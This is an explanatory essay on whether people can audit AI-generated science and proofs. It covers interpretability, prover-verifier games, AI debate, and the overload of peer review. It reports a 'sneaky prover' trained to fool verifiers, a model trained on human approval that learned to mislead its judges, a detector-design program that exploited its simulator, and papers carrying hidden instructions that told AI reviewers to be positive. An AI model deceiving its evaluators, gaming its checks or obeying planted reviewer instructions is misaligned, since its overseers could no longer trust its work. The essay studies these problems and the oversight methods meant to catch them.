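A person still has to choose a formula from the frontier, or give the program a rule for choosing. PySR, a widely used program, looks for the point where accuracy improves most for the length added. *SymTorch* (2026) gives PySR's rule, which is to take the logarithm of the factor by which the error falls and divide it by the added length. Going from a to 3.09a scores about 0.5, and going from there to a√a scores about 6.5. PySR would therefore choose a√a, the law that Johannes Kepler found in 1618.

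Anyone who knows Kepler's law can apply it to a new planet, but nobody could explain why it held until Isaac Newton derived it from gravity about seventy years later. Scientists can likewise use symbolic regression to find a pattern that they still have to explain.

In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of data about the movements of the Sun, planets and large moons, then searched for a formula that matched the force the network had learned. They found Newton's law of gravitation, even though they hadn't given the network the planets' masses. But they had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network, which greatly narrowed the search.

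Few problems have such a neat answer. *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested several methods on data with no known formula. The best formulas of length 10 or less accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation (an R² of about 0.56). More accurate formulas were three times as long.

The formula that copies a network most accurately isn't always the most useful. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fitted formulas to a network that predicts how a system changes from moment to moment. The formula that best matched those changes had a length of 30, but one of length 23 simulated a whole run better.

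### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero became a superhuman chess player by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network nevertheless contained many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

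When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many continuations and prefers one. Its network turns each position in them into a list of numbers, which has 16,384 entries in one of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied. They represented a concept as a vector, a second list of the same length. To score a position, they multiplied each of its numbers by the matching number in the vector and added the results. They required every position in the preferred continuation to score at least as high as the corresponding position in a rejected one.

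If the vector had only three numbers, it might be (0, 2, −1). A position (5, 4, 1) in the preferred continuation would score 8 − 1 = 7, and a position (5, 1, 2) in the rejected one would score 2 − 2 = 0. Many vectors can meet such requirements. Schut and colleagues chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most entries zero.

They then discarded most of the candidates. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the final version about positions illustrating that concept. They trained the weaker version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They also compared how well each vector could be reconstructed from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and dropped 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because they didn't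 look new enough.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. They first solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles. Nobody gave them a name or explanation for any concept. In total, they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying its continuations and in 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. Each grandmaster improved by between 6 and 42 percentage points. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

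In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to come out ahead with a queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants, each of whom saw different concepts, and the first round may simply have primed them to look for strange moves. The researchers compared the weaker AlphaZero with a copy trained on random positions, but they had no similar control group for the grandmasters. Having a few more grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions would help distinguish learning a concept from getting used to the machine's style.

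The grandmasters could apply some of the ideas, but Schut and colleagues had trouble putting them into words. They described one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warned that any label would oversimplify it. Being able to apply an idea but not explain it falls short of intelligibility. The easiest concepts to detect in a network also may not be the most important ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers of another chess network, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play.

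### Reading biological models

Biologists want to know what neural networks trained on proteins and on gene activity in single cells have learned. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal numbers as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then look for what the inputs that activate a feature have in common.

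Examining a model's internal features has produced at least one hypothesis that people could test. Elana Simon and James Zou studied ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, and found a feature that responds to a short pattern called a Nudix box. It also responded to a protein for which the Swiss-Prot database listed no such pattern. This suggested that the protein's entry was incomplete, and another database, InterPro, did list the pattern. The discovery was small, because it corrected a record and revealed no new biology.

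Results for single-cell models are more doubtful. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports extracting a compact algorithm for blood cell development from one such model, after screening dozens of hypotheses against criteria registered in advance. But *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) found that a model's attention, which measures how strongly it connects one gene with another, mainly reflects which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. Two genes may be active together because a third controls both, and then switching one off would not affect the other.

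The tool people use to study a model also affects what they find. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), training the sparse autoencoder on cells from several tissues made the features look 16 percentage points more biologically coherent, although the model itself hadn't changed.

### Strange detectors

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them, sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms set at right angles. A passing wave slightly changes the lengths of the arms, which alters the light that comes back. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, final version 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to search for better detector layouts.

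Urania starts with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, which divide a beam of light. Even a 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, including distances, laser powers and how much light each mirror lets through. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so the program can change the layout by adjusting numbers smoothly. It improves thousands of starting designs in a simulator, then removes parts that make no difference. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found more than 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade to the LIGO detectors, even when Voyager's settings had been optimised for the same task.

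Krenn and colleagues explain three of these designs in detail:

- The broadband design is for signals across a wide range of frequencies. Light pushes on the mirrors and so creates noise, but this noise is linked to fluctuations in the light itself. A three-kilometre filter lets the detector measure a combination in which much of the noise cancels. Physicists already knew this trick in theory.
- The supernova design has a pair of ten-gram mirrors that light can easily push. They act like a spring, which makes the signal about a thousand times stronger and adds only a little noise.
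- The post-merger design is for the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars. Krenn and colleagues found it the least intuitive. To make it simple enough to explain, they gave up half its sensitivity.

Simplifying the post-merger design reduces the volume of space it could search by more than it reduces sensitivity. The original is on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager, so it could detect collisions 4.1 times as far away, in about 69 times the volume of space. At half that sensitivity, it would cover only about 9 times Voyager's volume.

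Understanding an AI-generated design can take months, according to a Quanta Magazine passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the Detection of Gravity Waves* (2025). In that account, an extra three-kilometre ring looked absurd to Rana Adhikari until his team realised that it "probably" used principles Russian physicists had identified decades before. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, on the website of Adhikari's group, instead explains the broadband design as a new way of recycling the signal inside the detector. The two accounts may describe the same effect, but a design can evidently be explained more or less fully.

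Most of the other designs have no such detailed explanation. Krenn and colleagues recognise a feature that many of them share, lasers that feed the arms from the side, but Hanks reported in The Debrief in 2025 that many of the designs' tricks were still baffling.

People also had to notice when Urania was exploiting the simulator. When it tested each design at too few frequencies, it produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at those frequencies. The simplified designs at first had far too much noise from heat in their mirrors, so Krenn and colleagues re-optimised them with longer spaces between the mirrors.

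### Does the artefact describe what the system relies on?

A simplified explanation may leave out the parts that matter. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation completely faithful to an opaque model would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere. For example, a formula that agrees with a network on 98 of 100 patients might describe the common cases perfectly but miss a rare illness that the other two patients share.

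This objection is serious only when people trust the artefact because they trust the system that produced it. Anyone can run FunSearch's program and check the 512 cards without knowing what went on inside the language model. Researchers can simulate the simplified post-merger detector directly, so its differences from Urania's original don't matter. But a formula copied from an accurate network may be much less accurate than the network.

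The obvious remedy is to test the formula directly. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ran symbolic regression 50 times on a network's predictions for 196 questions to see which formulas kept appearing. It then scored the formulas against what happened, so its accuracy claims don't depend on how closely a formula matches the network.

A formula can pass that test and still misdescribe the network. People have to interfere with a system to find out what it relies on. Krenn and colleagues did this with the supernova design by simulating it with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move. The thousandfold amplification disappeared, as their explanation predicted. In an earlier version of the chess study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues strengthened a concept's vector inside AlphaZero's network to see whether its moves changed accordingly. If the vector accompanied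 good moves without influencing them, strengthening it should have had little effect.

Such tests can also mislead. A network may have a second way of reaching the same answer, so removing a part it normally uses might change nothing. Strengthening a concept too much can push the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. It helps to compare the result with the effect of a random vector of the same size. Repeating the analysis with a differently trained tool also helps, since the single-cell results varied so much from one autoencoder to another.

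Even a perfectly faithful account of a model may be wrong about nature. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) objects that interpretability research explains "the *model*, not the *world*". For example, a faithful account of the networks that partly memorised where small molecules attach to proteins would include that memorisation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore recommends turning whatever people find in a model into a precise hypothesis and testing its predictions without the model where possible.

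InterPro provided this kind of test for the Nudix box because it identifies such patterns by other means. Chess players can test AlphaZero's queen sacrifice even more easily by playing on from that position or giving it to another chess program.

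## Can AI systems write explanations that people can audit?

People can read a short program or formula directly, but someone has to explain a 166-page proof or a million lines of code to them. An AI system can write that explanation in minutes, but the reader then has to judge whether it is right without already understanding the proof or code.

### What an auditable summary contains

An auditable summary is a short account that lets a reader trace each claim to evidence and check it. It lists the claims separately, shows which ones depend on others, points to the evidence for each and says what nobody has checked. Here is one for a proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do:

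| | Claim | Depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The product of two numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1. | | (4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1 |
| B | Every number that leaves remainder 3 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. | A | The number is odd, so all its prime factors are odd. If they all left remainder 1, so would the number. |
| C | Multiply any finite list of these primes together, multiply by 4 and subtract 1. The result, N, leaves remainder 3, and no prime on the list divides it. | | Each prime on the list divides N + 1, so it can't also divide N. |
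| D | No finite list contains all these primes. | B, C | N has a prime factor of this kind that is not on the list. |

*Not checked:* that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, which B takes from a textbook.

If claims B and D depend on claim A and claim C does not, an auditor who finds a mistake in A knows that it puts B and D in doubt but not C. With a longer summary, the auditor might check only a random sample of the claims. If 5 per cent of 1,000 claims misdescribe their evidence, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one claim is wrong, the chance falls to 6 per cent. A single wrong claim can invalidate a proof, so the auditor should start with the claims that support the most others.

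### Giving a talk and taking questions

At a Stanford symposium in 2026, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should expect more from an AI-written proof than correctness. He called for "proof digestion", which means streamlining a proof, explaining it to others and connecting it to past work and future directions. According to The Stanford Daily, he measures success by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions".

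Questions are a harder test than the talk, which a speaker can memorise. Suppose someone asks whether the proof above also works for primes that leave remainder 1. A speaker who had only learned the table might suggest adding 1 instead of subtracting it. But if the list contains only the prime 5, this gives 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 = 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3. Someone who understands the proof can see that B fails, because the product of two numbers that leave remainder 3 leaves remainder 1.

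An AI system could probably answer that question too, but Tao wants people to think more clearly about mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same symposium that people may be able to outsource thinking in the next few years, but not understanding.

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) described on Mastodon what a field could lose if people do not digest a solution. He wrote that solving the problem would not radically change weather prediction, because people already know how well their simulations work. Until recently, he had expected AI tools to help solve the problem and also prepare the next round of progress. He now feared a mainly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

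### Training a model to be checked

DeepSeek's R1-Zero received the same reward for a muddled solution as for a clear one. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to change that incentive with a training game. A strong model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover must get the verifier to accept a correct solution when it plays the "helpful" role and a wrong one when it plays the "sneaky" role. After each round of training, the researchers retrain the verifier on the new solutions, including those that fooled it.

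Suppose the verifier gives a clear, correct solution a score of 0.9 and a cryptic, correct one 0.4. The helpful prover gets a higher reward for the clear one, so training favours clear solutions. The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from rewarding a confident tone alone. If the verifier did so, it would accept the sneaky prover's confident nonsense, and would then learn from those mistakes in the next round.

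Kirchner and colleagues also tested the solutions on people who had limited time to judge them. When they trained a model only to get correct answers, its solutions became harder to judge, and people made nearly twice as many errors. As training with the game went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone, a shortfall the researchers called a legibility tax. The game also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people, who became worse at spotting its mistakes.

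The game needs problems with known answers, which research problems don't have. DeepSeek partly got around this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) by having a verifier grade written proofs directly. A complete proof scores 1, a sound proof with small errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scores 0. Another grader checks whether the faults the verifier reports are real, because the verifier could otherwise give the right score but invent the faults. The prover must also assess its own proof, and its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. A prover that submits a proof that scores 0.5 earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 if it accurately describes the faults, but at most 0.50 if it calls the proof perfect.

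This penalises missing steps and overconfidence, two of the problems people have had with AI-written papers. But a proof can earn full marks without indicating which steps matter, the omission Gómez-Serrano complained about in the Navier–Stokes manuscript.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, train one model only to get correct answers and a second to rewrite the first one's solutions in a form that a verifier can check, while keeping the answer. That should avoid much of the legibility tax, but the rewritten solution can give a different argument from the original.

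### Debate

If a summary is too long to check, two AI systems could debate it in front of a judge weaker than either, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). One system defends the summary's argument and the other names the part it thinks is wrong. The defender breaks that part into smaller parts, the critic picks one of those, and so on. If they divide an argument of a million steps into tenths each time, they reach a single step after six rounds, and the judge reads only six short exchanges and that step.

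In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debate helped human judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters had read. The judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly, against 60 per cent without a debate. A program confirmed that the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine. Quotations can supply information these judges lacked, but someone reading a hard proof already has the full text and lacks the ability to follow it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent benefit from debate over letting the judge answer alone when the judge and debaters had the same information.

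More recent results are also mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging disputed factual claims was up to about ten percentage points higher after hearing two AI systems argue than after hearing from one adviser. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer, a gap that in chess gives the stronger player about ten times the weaker one's score. The estimate was 52 per cent for a debate game, much higher than for the three other games tested but still too low for someone who needs to know that a proof is correct.

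Debate can also fail, particularly when arguments are long, because a dishonest debater can present an argument whose flaw neither side can find. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion doesn't follow but unable to name the bad step. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into parts, and the estimator gives each a probability without having to say where the flaw is. The prover then argues that one estimate is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that part.

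They prove that an honest player can win this game if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't overturn it. Long proofs are not stable. In a proof of 10,000 steps with independent errors, raising the estimated chance that each step is right from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent raises the chance that the whole proof is right from 37 to 90 per cent. No judge can distinguish between those two estimates. The method is better suited to scientific claims that rest on several independent experiments.

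Lean's kernel can check every step of a proof, so nobody needs to debate whether the proof is valid. Debaters could still argue about whether an English summary describes the code, and each could quote lines that a program would confirm are in the code, as Khan and colleagues' debaters did with the story.

### A readable Navier–Stokes proof

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have rewritten OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) covers the first half and came out about three weeks after the original. *Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) completed the account in November. They claim no original mathematical contribution and acknowledge using AI tools to draft and polish the first paper. Their readable version runs to about 280 pages across the two papers, compared with 166 for OpenAI's.

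The paper is organised much like an auditable summary. Part I builds a swirling flow that collapses towards a point, and Part II uses six listed properties of that flow. A reader can start with Part II, assume the six properties, and later check that Part I proves them.

The introduction to Part II also explains the main mechanism. The collapsing flow almost satisfies the equations, but some momentum is missing in a ring around its axis, and an outside force that supplied it would not stay smooth. Rapid ripples in the velocity, called pulses, supply it instead. A ripple can carry momentum on average even though its velocity averages to zero. For example, if its outward and sideways velocities are both proportional to cos x, the momentum it carries is proportional to their product and therefore to cos² x, which averages 1/2.

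The momentum a pulse carries depends on the square of its strength, so reversing the pulse doesn't reverse the momentum. Lei and Ren use two families of pulses that carry momentum in different directions. By adding positive amounts of each, they can produce momentum in any direction in the wedge between the two, but none outside it. They therefore have to design the collapsing flow in Part I so that the missing momentum lies inside that wedge. Someone reading Part I without knowing about the pulses would find this condition arbitrary.

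The first pulses leave smaller errors, which may point outside the wedge. Adding weak pulses that overlap with the first ones corrects these errors. If a pulse of strength 10 gets an addition of −0.1, the momentum goes from 10², or 100, to 9.9², or 98.01. Nearly all of the change is the cross term, 2 × 10 × (−0.1) = −2. An addition of +0.1 would make this term +2. So weak pulses can correct errors in any direction, and the leftover 0.01 becomes a smaller error to correct in the next round. Repeating this makes the remaining force smooth.

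Lei and Ren also streamlined the proof and connected it to older work. The pulses can grow only if a quantity called κ, which compares the shear in the flow with its rotation, is greater than 2. They introduced a simpler linear model to explain how the flow's inner core meets this condition. In this model, κ is above 3 at the core's edge, and in the full equations it is still at least 2.5. They also point out that for a simple column of swirling fluid, the condition κ > 2 is equivalent to a test for instability that Leibovich and Stewartson published in 1983.

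They also clarify how the proof relates to its predecessors. Lei and Ren cite the related work of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, but explain that those constructions use the existing flow to amplify finer and finer layers, whereas OpenAI's pulses supply momentum missing from a collapsing flow. A specialist looking for a new idea in the proof can start with that difference.

Someone presenting these papers could answer questions about them. For example, OpenAI described the vortex as stretching out like spaghetti, and a listener might ask how quickly it gets thinner relative to its height. In Lei and Ren's formulas, the width shrinks like λ and the height like λ to the power 1 − δ, where δ is less than 1/200. When the width has shrunk a millionfold, the height-to-width ratio has grown by at most about 7 per cent.

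Lei and Ren's changes are good evidence that at least two people outside OpenAI understand the construction well. Other researchers have also started to use it. By mid-September, *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) had compared the construction with a known exact solution and given physical names to the variables in OpenAI's manuscript, such as "anisotropy exponent" for the number that sets how differently the width and height shrink. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), from November, cites Part I alongside the original. But "readable" is Lei and Ren's own description. Buckmaster, Maynard and Gómez-Serrano criticised the September manuscript, and their opinion of the new papers would be better evidence.

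The new version also needs checking. Lei and Ren depart from OpenAI's text in places, for example by reconstructing the pressure once per round of corrections instead of several times. They cite the passages they changed, which is what an auditor needs. But Bastounis and colleagues had already found that the Lean code differs from OpenAI's manuscript. There are now three versions of the argument, and Lean's kernel has checked only the one written in Lean.

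### Explaining Yang–Mills from the code

The Yang–Mills proof is much less well understood, since even the committee of physicists did not claim to fully understand the manuscript. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the claims in the text. No human-written account comparable to Lei and Ren's seems to have appeared by early December.

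Within hours of the Lean code's release on 10 November, outside groups were publishing explanations that AI agents had derived from it, without waiting for the manuscript. The code is a sensible starting point because the kernel checked the code, not the manuscript. It is unclear how accurate these explanations are. Agents explaining a million lines probably have to summarise summaries, and errors accumulate. If each of three layers of summary keeps 95 per cent of the important points correct, only about 86 per cent would still be correct after all three. Outsiders could compare two explanations that different systems wrote from the same code and check the points on which they disagree.

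Some Lean projects already provide explanations that are easier to audit. *lgt*, a library about Yang–Mills theory on a grid, includes automatically written English summaries that go through its main files one declaration at a time. Each summary links to the code and to the results that a proof depends on. The library also states that its main result, a mass gap, applies only on the grid and when the force is strong. A reader who missed those limits might think it had solved the second half of the prize problem. However, the summaries don't show which declarations contain the main idea of the proof.

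*Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) uses a code library and a book to explain a kind of algebra that physicists also use. People chose the targets and definitions, and AI agents wrote all the code and the first drafts of the chapters. Several other AI models reviewed every chapter, and any statements they found to claim too much were corrected or narrowed. The word "unconditional" is used only for theorems with no unproved assumptions left. The agents also had to record every dead end and any counterexamples, some of which appear in the book. Failed attempts help readers see why the successful route looks the way it does, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript had no such record.

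A long explanation is worth much less if no formal proof supports it and no human has read it. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman have a manuscript of about a thousand pages on three-dimensional Yang–Mills theory. They also say they have an existence proof in four dimensions, but *Secret Unified Physics Slop* describes it as tens of thousands of pages of unchecked and useless text.

### When an explanation misleads

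An explanation may describe a different argument from the one it is supposed to explain. For example, GPT-6 Astra turned a wrong proof about a polynomial into correct Lean code, so the code and the proof gave different arguments. Summaries of scientific papers can also misstate their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025) compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the original texts and found that many turned a limited finding into a general one, for example by changing "the treatment worked in these patients" to "the treatment works". AI summaries were nearly five times as likely to do this as summaries written by people, and asking the models to be accurate did not help. The models tested are now old, but comparing summaries with their sources is still useful. An auditable summary makes this easier by linking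 each claim to the original sentence.

Fluent text can also persuade people without informing them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a model on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge its answers. The training made people more likely to approve the answers but did not make the answers more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. Unlike the sneaky prover, this model had not been told to deceive anyone.

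AI explanations are less reliable when the request contains a false premise. *BrokenMath* (2025) altered competition problems to make their statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model tested, accepted the false statement 29 per cent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but anyone who asks an AI system to explain why a theorem holds should first check that it does, which is easy for a theorem proved in Lean.

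Readers also overrate how much they have understood. Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, lower after trying to write out how the devices work. AI explanations can have the same effect. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

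Asking readers whether an explanation was clear is therefore a poor test. A better one is to ask them a question that the text doesn't answer directly. For the Navier–Stokes proof, an examiner could ask what would go wrong if the missing momentum pointed outside the wedge. Someone who has followed the argument will say that one family of pulses would need a negative amount, and that a square can't be negative. To find out whether Lei and Ren's version is easier to understand, the examiner could give it to one group of graduate students and OpenAI's manuscript to another, allow both groups the same amount of time, and compare their answers.

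## Who checks the work when there is more of it than reviewers can read?

An examiner could test graduate students on two versions of one proof, but nobody has time to do that for hundreds of proofs. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day in October 2026, when reviewers in many fields were already overloaded.

### The load on reviewers

Sloman (2026) reports in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that by June 2026 journal editors were receiving more AI-written proofs than they could vet. AI conferences publish better data on submissions and reviews than journals do. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it needed more than 20,000 reviewers. Another, ICLR, received over 19,000 papers for its 2026 meeting. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI systems had entirely written 21 per cent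 of the ICLR reviews but only about 1 per cent of the papers. In March 2026 a third conference, ICML, rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of its submissions, because reviewers connected with those papers had used language models after agreeing not to.

Authors use AI more often to help with writing than to produce a whole paper. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had altered the text of up to 22 per cent of computer science papers and up to 9 per cent of mathematics papers. Their data end in September 2024, so the shares are probably higher now. Kusumegi and colleagues found in 2025 that researchers who seemed to use language models posted about a third more papers on arXiv, the website where most mathematicians share their work before publication. They also found that polished prose was no longer a sign of good work, so editors have lost a quick way to decide what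 to read first.

arXiv does not referee papers, but its volunteer moderators check that they are suitable. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking survey articles and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review, because it was getting hundreds of surveys a month. In 2026 arXiv added a penalty for authors whose papers contain clear proof that nobody checked an AI system's output, such as invented references. They receive a one-year ban, and afterwards can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Both rules protect the moderators, but they send more work to journals and conferences.

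### How the unread stock grows

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts in its October release. If two specialists each need 40 hours to check a manuscript properly, and 300 qualified people can each spare 200 hours a year, they have 60,000 hours in total, enough to check 750 manuscripts a year. The remaining 719 would occupy them for about eleven and a half months. These inputs are guesses, and a hard paper can take a referee months.

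If companies release more manuscripts than people can read, the unread stock grows every year by the difference:

| | Released per year | Read per year | Unread after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One such release a year | 719 | 750 | 0 |
| Two a year | 1,438 | 750 | 2,064 |
| One a month | 8,628 | 750 | 23,634 |
| One a month, with reading four times as fast | 8,628 | 3,000 | 16,884 |

Keeping up with monthly releases at the original reading speed would take about 3,450 readers. That is equivalent to more than 40 per cent of the nearly 8,000 mathematicians who had endorsed the Fields medallists' statement by late September, and the readers would have to work in the right fields. On these assumptions, a field with twelve active researchers could check 30 manuscripts a year if they refereed nothing else.

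Formal proofs would reduce the reading time. About 42 per cent of the main results in the October release have one, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If the same share of manuscripts needed only five hours per manuscript from each reader, to compare the formal statement with the announced one, the total would fall from 57,520 hours to about 36,400, but readers would not understand the proofs they approved this way.

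Reviewers don't have to read everything. Many papers written by people have few readers, and an error in a paper that no one uses does little harm. It would make sense to start with the papers that other work depends on, but when AI systems also write the later papers, a result can become important before anyone has read it.

### Can AI systems do the reviewing?

AI systems can read fast enough. The organisers of AAAI, another AI conference, used one to review about 23,000 papers for their 2026 meeting in less than a day.

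The quality of such reviews is harder to judge. In 2024 Liang and colleagues compared comments by GPT-4, now a very old model, with those of human reviewers. For papers in Nature family journals, about 31 per cent of GPT-4's points matched one made by a given human reviewer, while two human reviewers matched each other about 29 per cent of the time. By this measure GPT-4 did about as well as a person, but the human reviewers agreed with each other on little. When NeurIPS sent some of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them, and about half the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

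Agreement with experts is therefore a weak test of whether a reviewer can find errors. A better test is to plant known errors in sound papers and count how many the reviewer catches. OpenAI entered an internal model in a challenge to prove ten research-level statements, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness there is "hard to establish without expert review".

Using several AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 papers are flawed and each reviewer misses 30 of them. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers together miss 9 and ten together miss almost none. But suppose 20 of the papers have a kind of flaw that every reviewer overlooks. Two reviewers then miss about 21 papers, and ten still miss 20. If the model that wrote the papers also overlooks this kind of flaw, it will be more likely to introduce it.

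Models seem to share blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Better models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Buying reviews from a second company is therefore not enough to make the reviews independent.

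Authors can also exploit an AI reviewer. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive. Even without hidden instructions, an author with access to the reviewer can keep rewriting a flawed paper until it passes. If each version independently has a 30 per cent chance of passing, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of the first five will pass.

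For checks to be independent, the reviewers would need to use different methods as well as come from different makers. One could search for counterexamples by computer, and another could try to prove the main lemma without seeing the author's argument. At least one should be a system the author couldn't practise on. Organisers could then plant errors to see whether the reviewers miss the same ones. Until then, an AI review is useful for finding problems, but a review that finds none should be treated as weak evidence that the work is correct.

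### Papers that nobody understands yet

In September 2026 OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead formed an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. AGMAI offers advice to any AI company, takes no payment and has no power over what the companies do.

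In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) expected that companies might ignore the group or use its words for publicity. But he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about badly presented results if they refused to say how to do better. One reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that if the companies had been interested in meeting academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help.

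AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September 2026, after more than 600 people had answered its survey. Its first recommendation is that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. The other recommendations are for companies that continue to do so, and they depend on whether anyone understands the AI-generated paper.

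If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, they should follow the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands it, the company has to do much more before and after releasing it. AGMAI doesn't say how to tell whether someone "fully understands" a paper, but Tao's test of giving a talk and taking questions would work.

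The table compares the main requests for papers that nobody understands with OpenAI's release a week later, as described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and press reports:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite whoever first had each idea, even if the model found it independently | Promised better citations in future |
| Write up each proof like a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and no private terminology | Promised better exposition in future; people edited the paper on the zeta function |
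| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers | Used its own GitHub repository, which keeps earlier versions; was still exploring alternatives |
| Give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the cost for each result | Gave an average for computing but no name or prompts; summarised the reasoning for 10 of 372 families |
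| Formalise proofs as far as possible and say what has not been formalised | Released Lean code for many results and promised more |
| Explain how problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Said that it had posed about 4,000 problems |
| Fund work on human understanding, and let existing non-profit bodies decide who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

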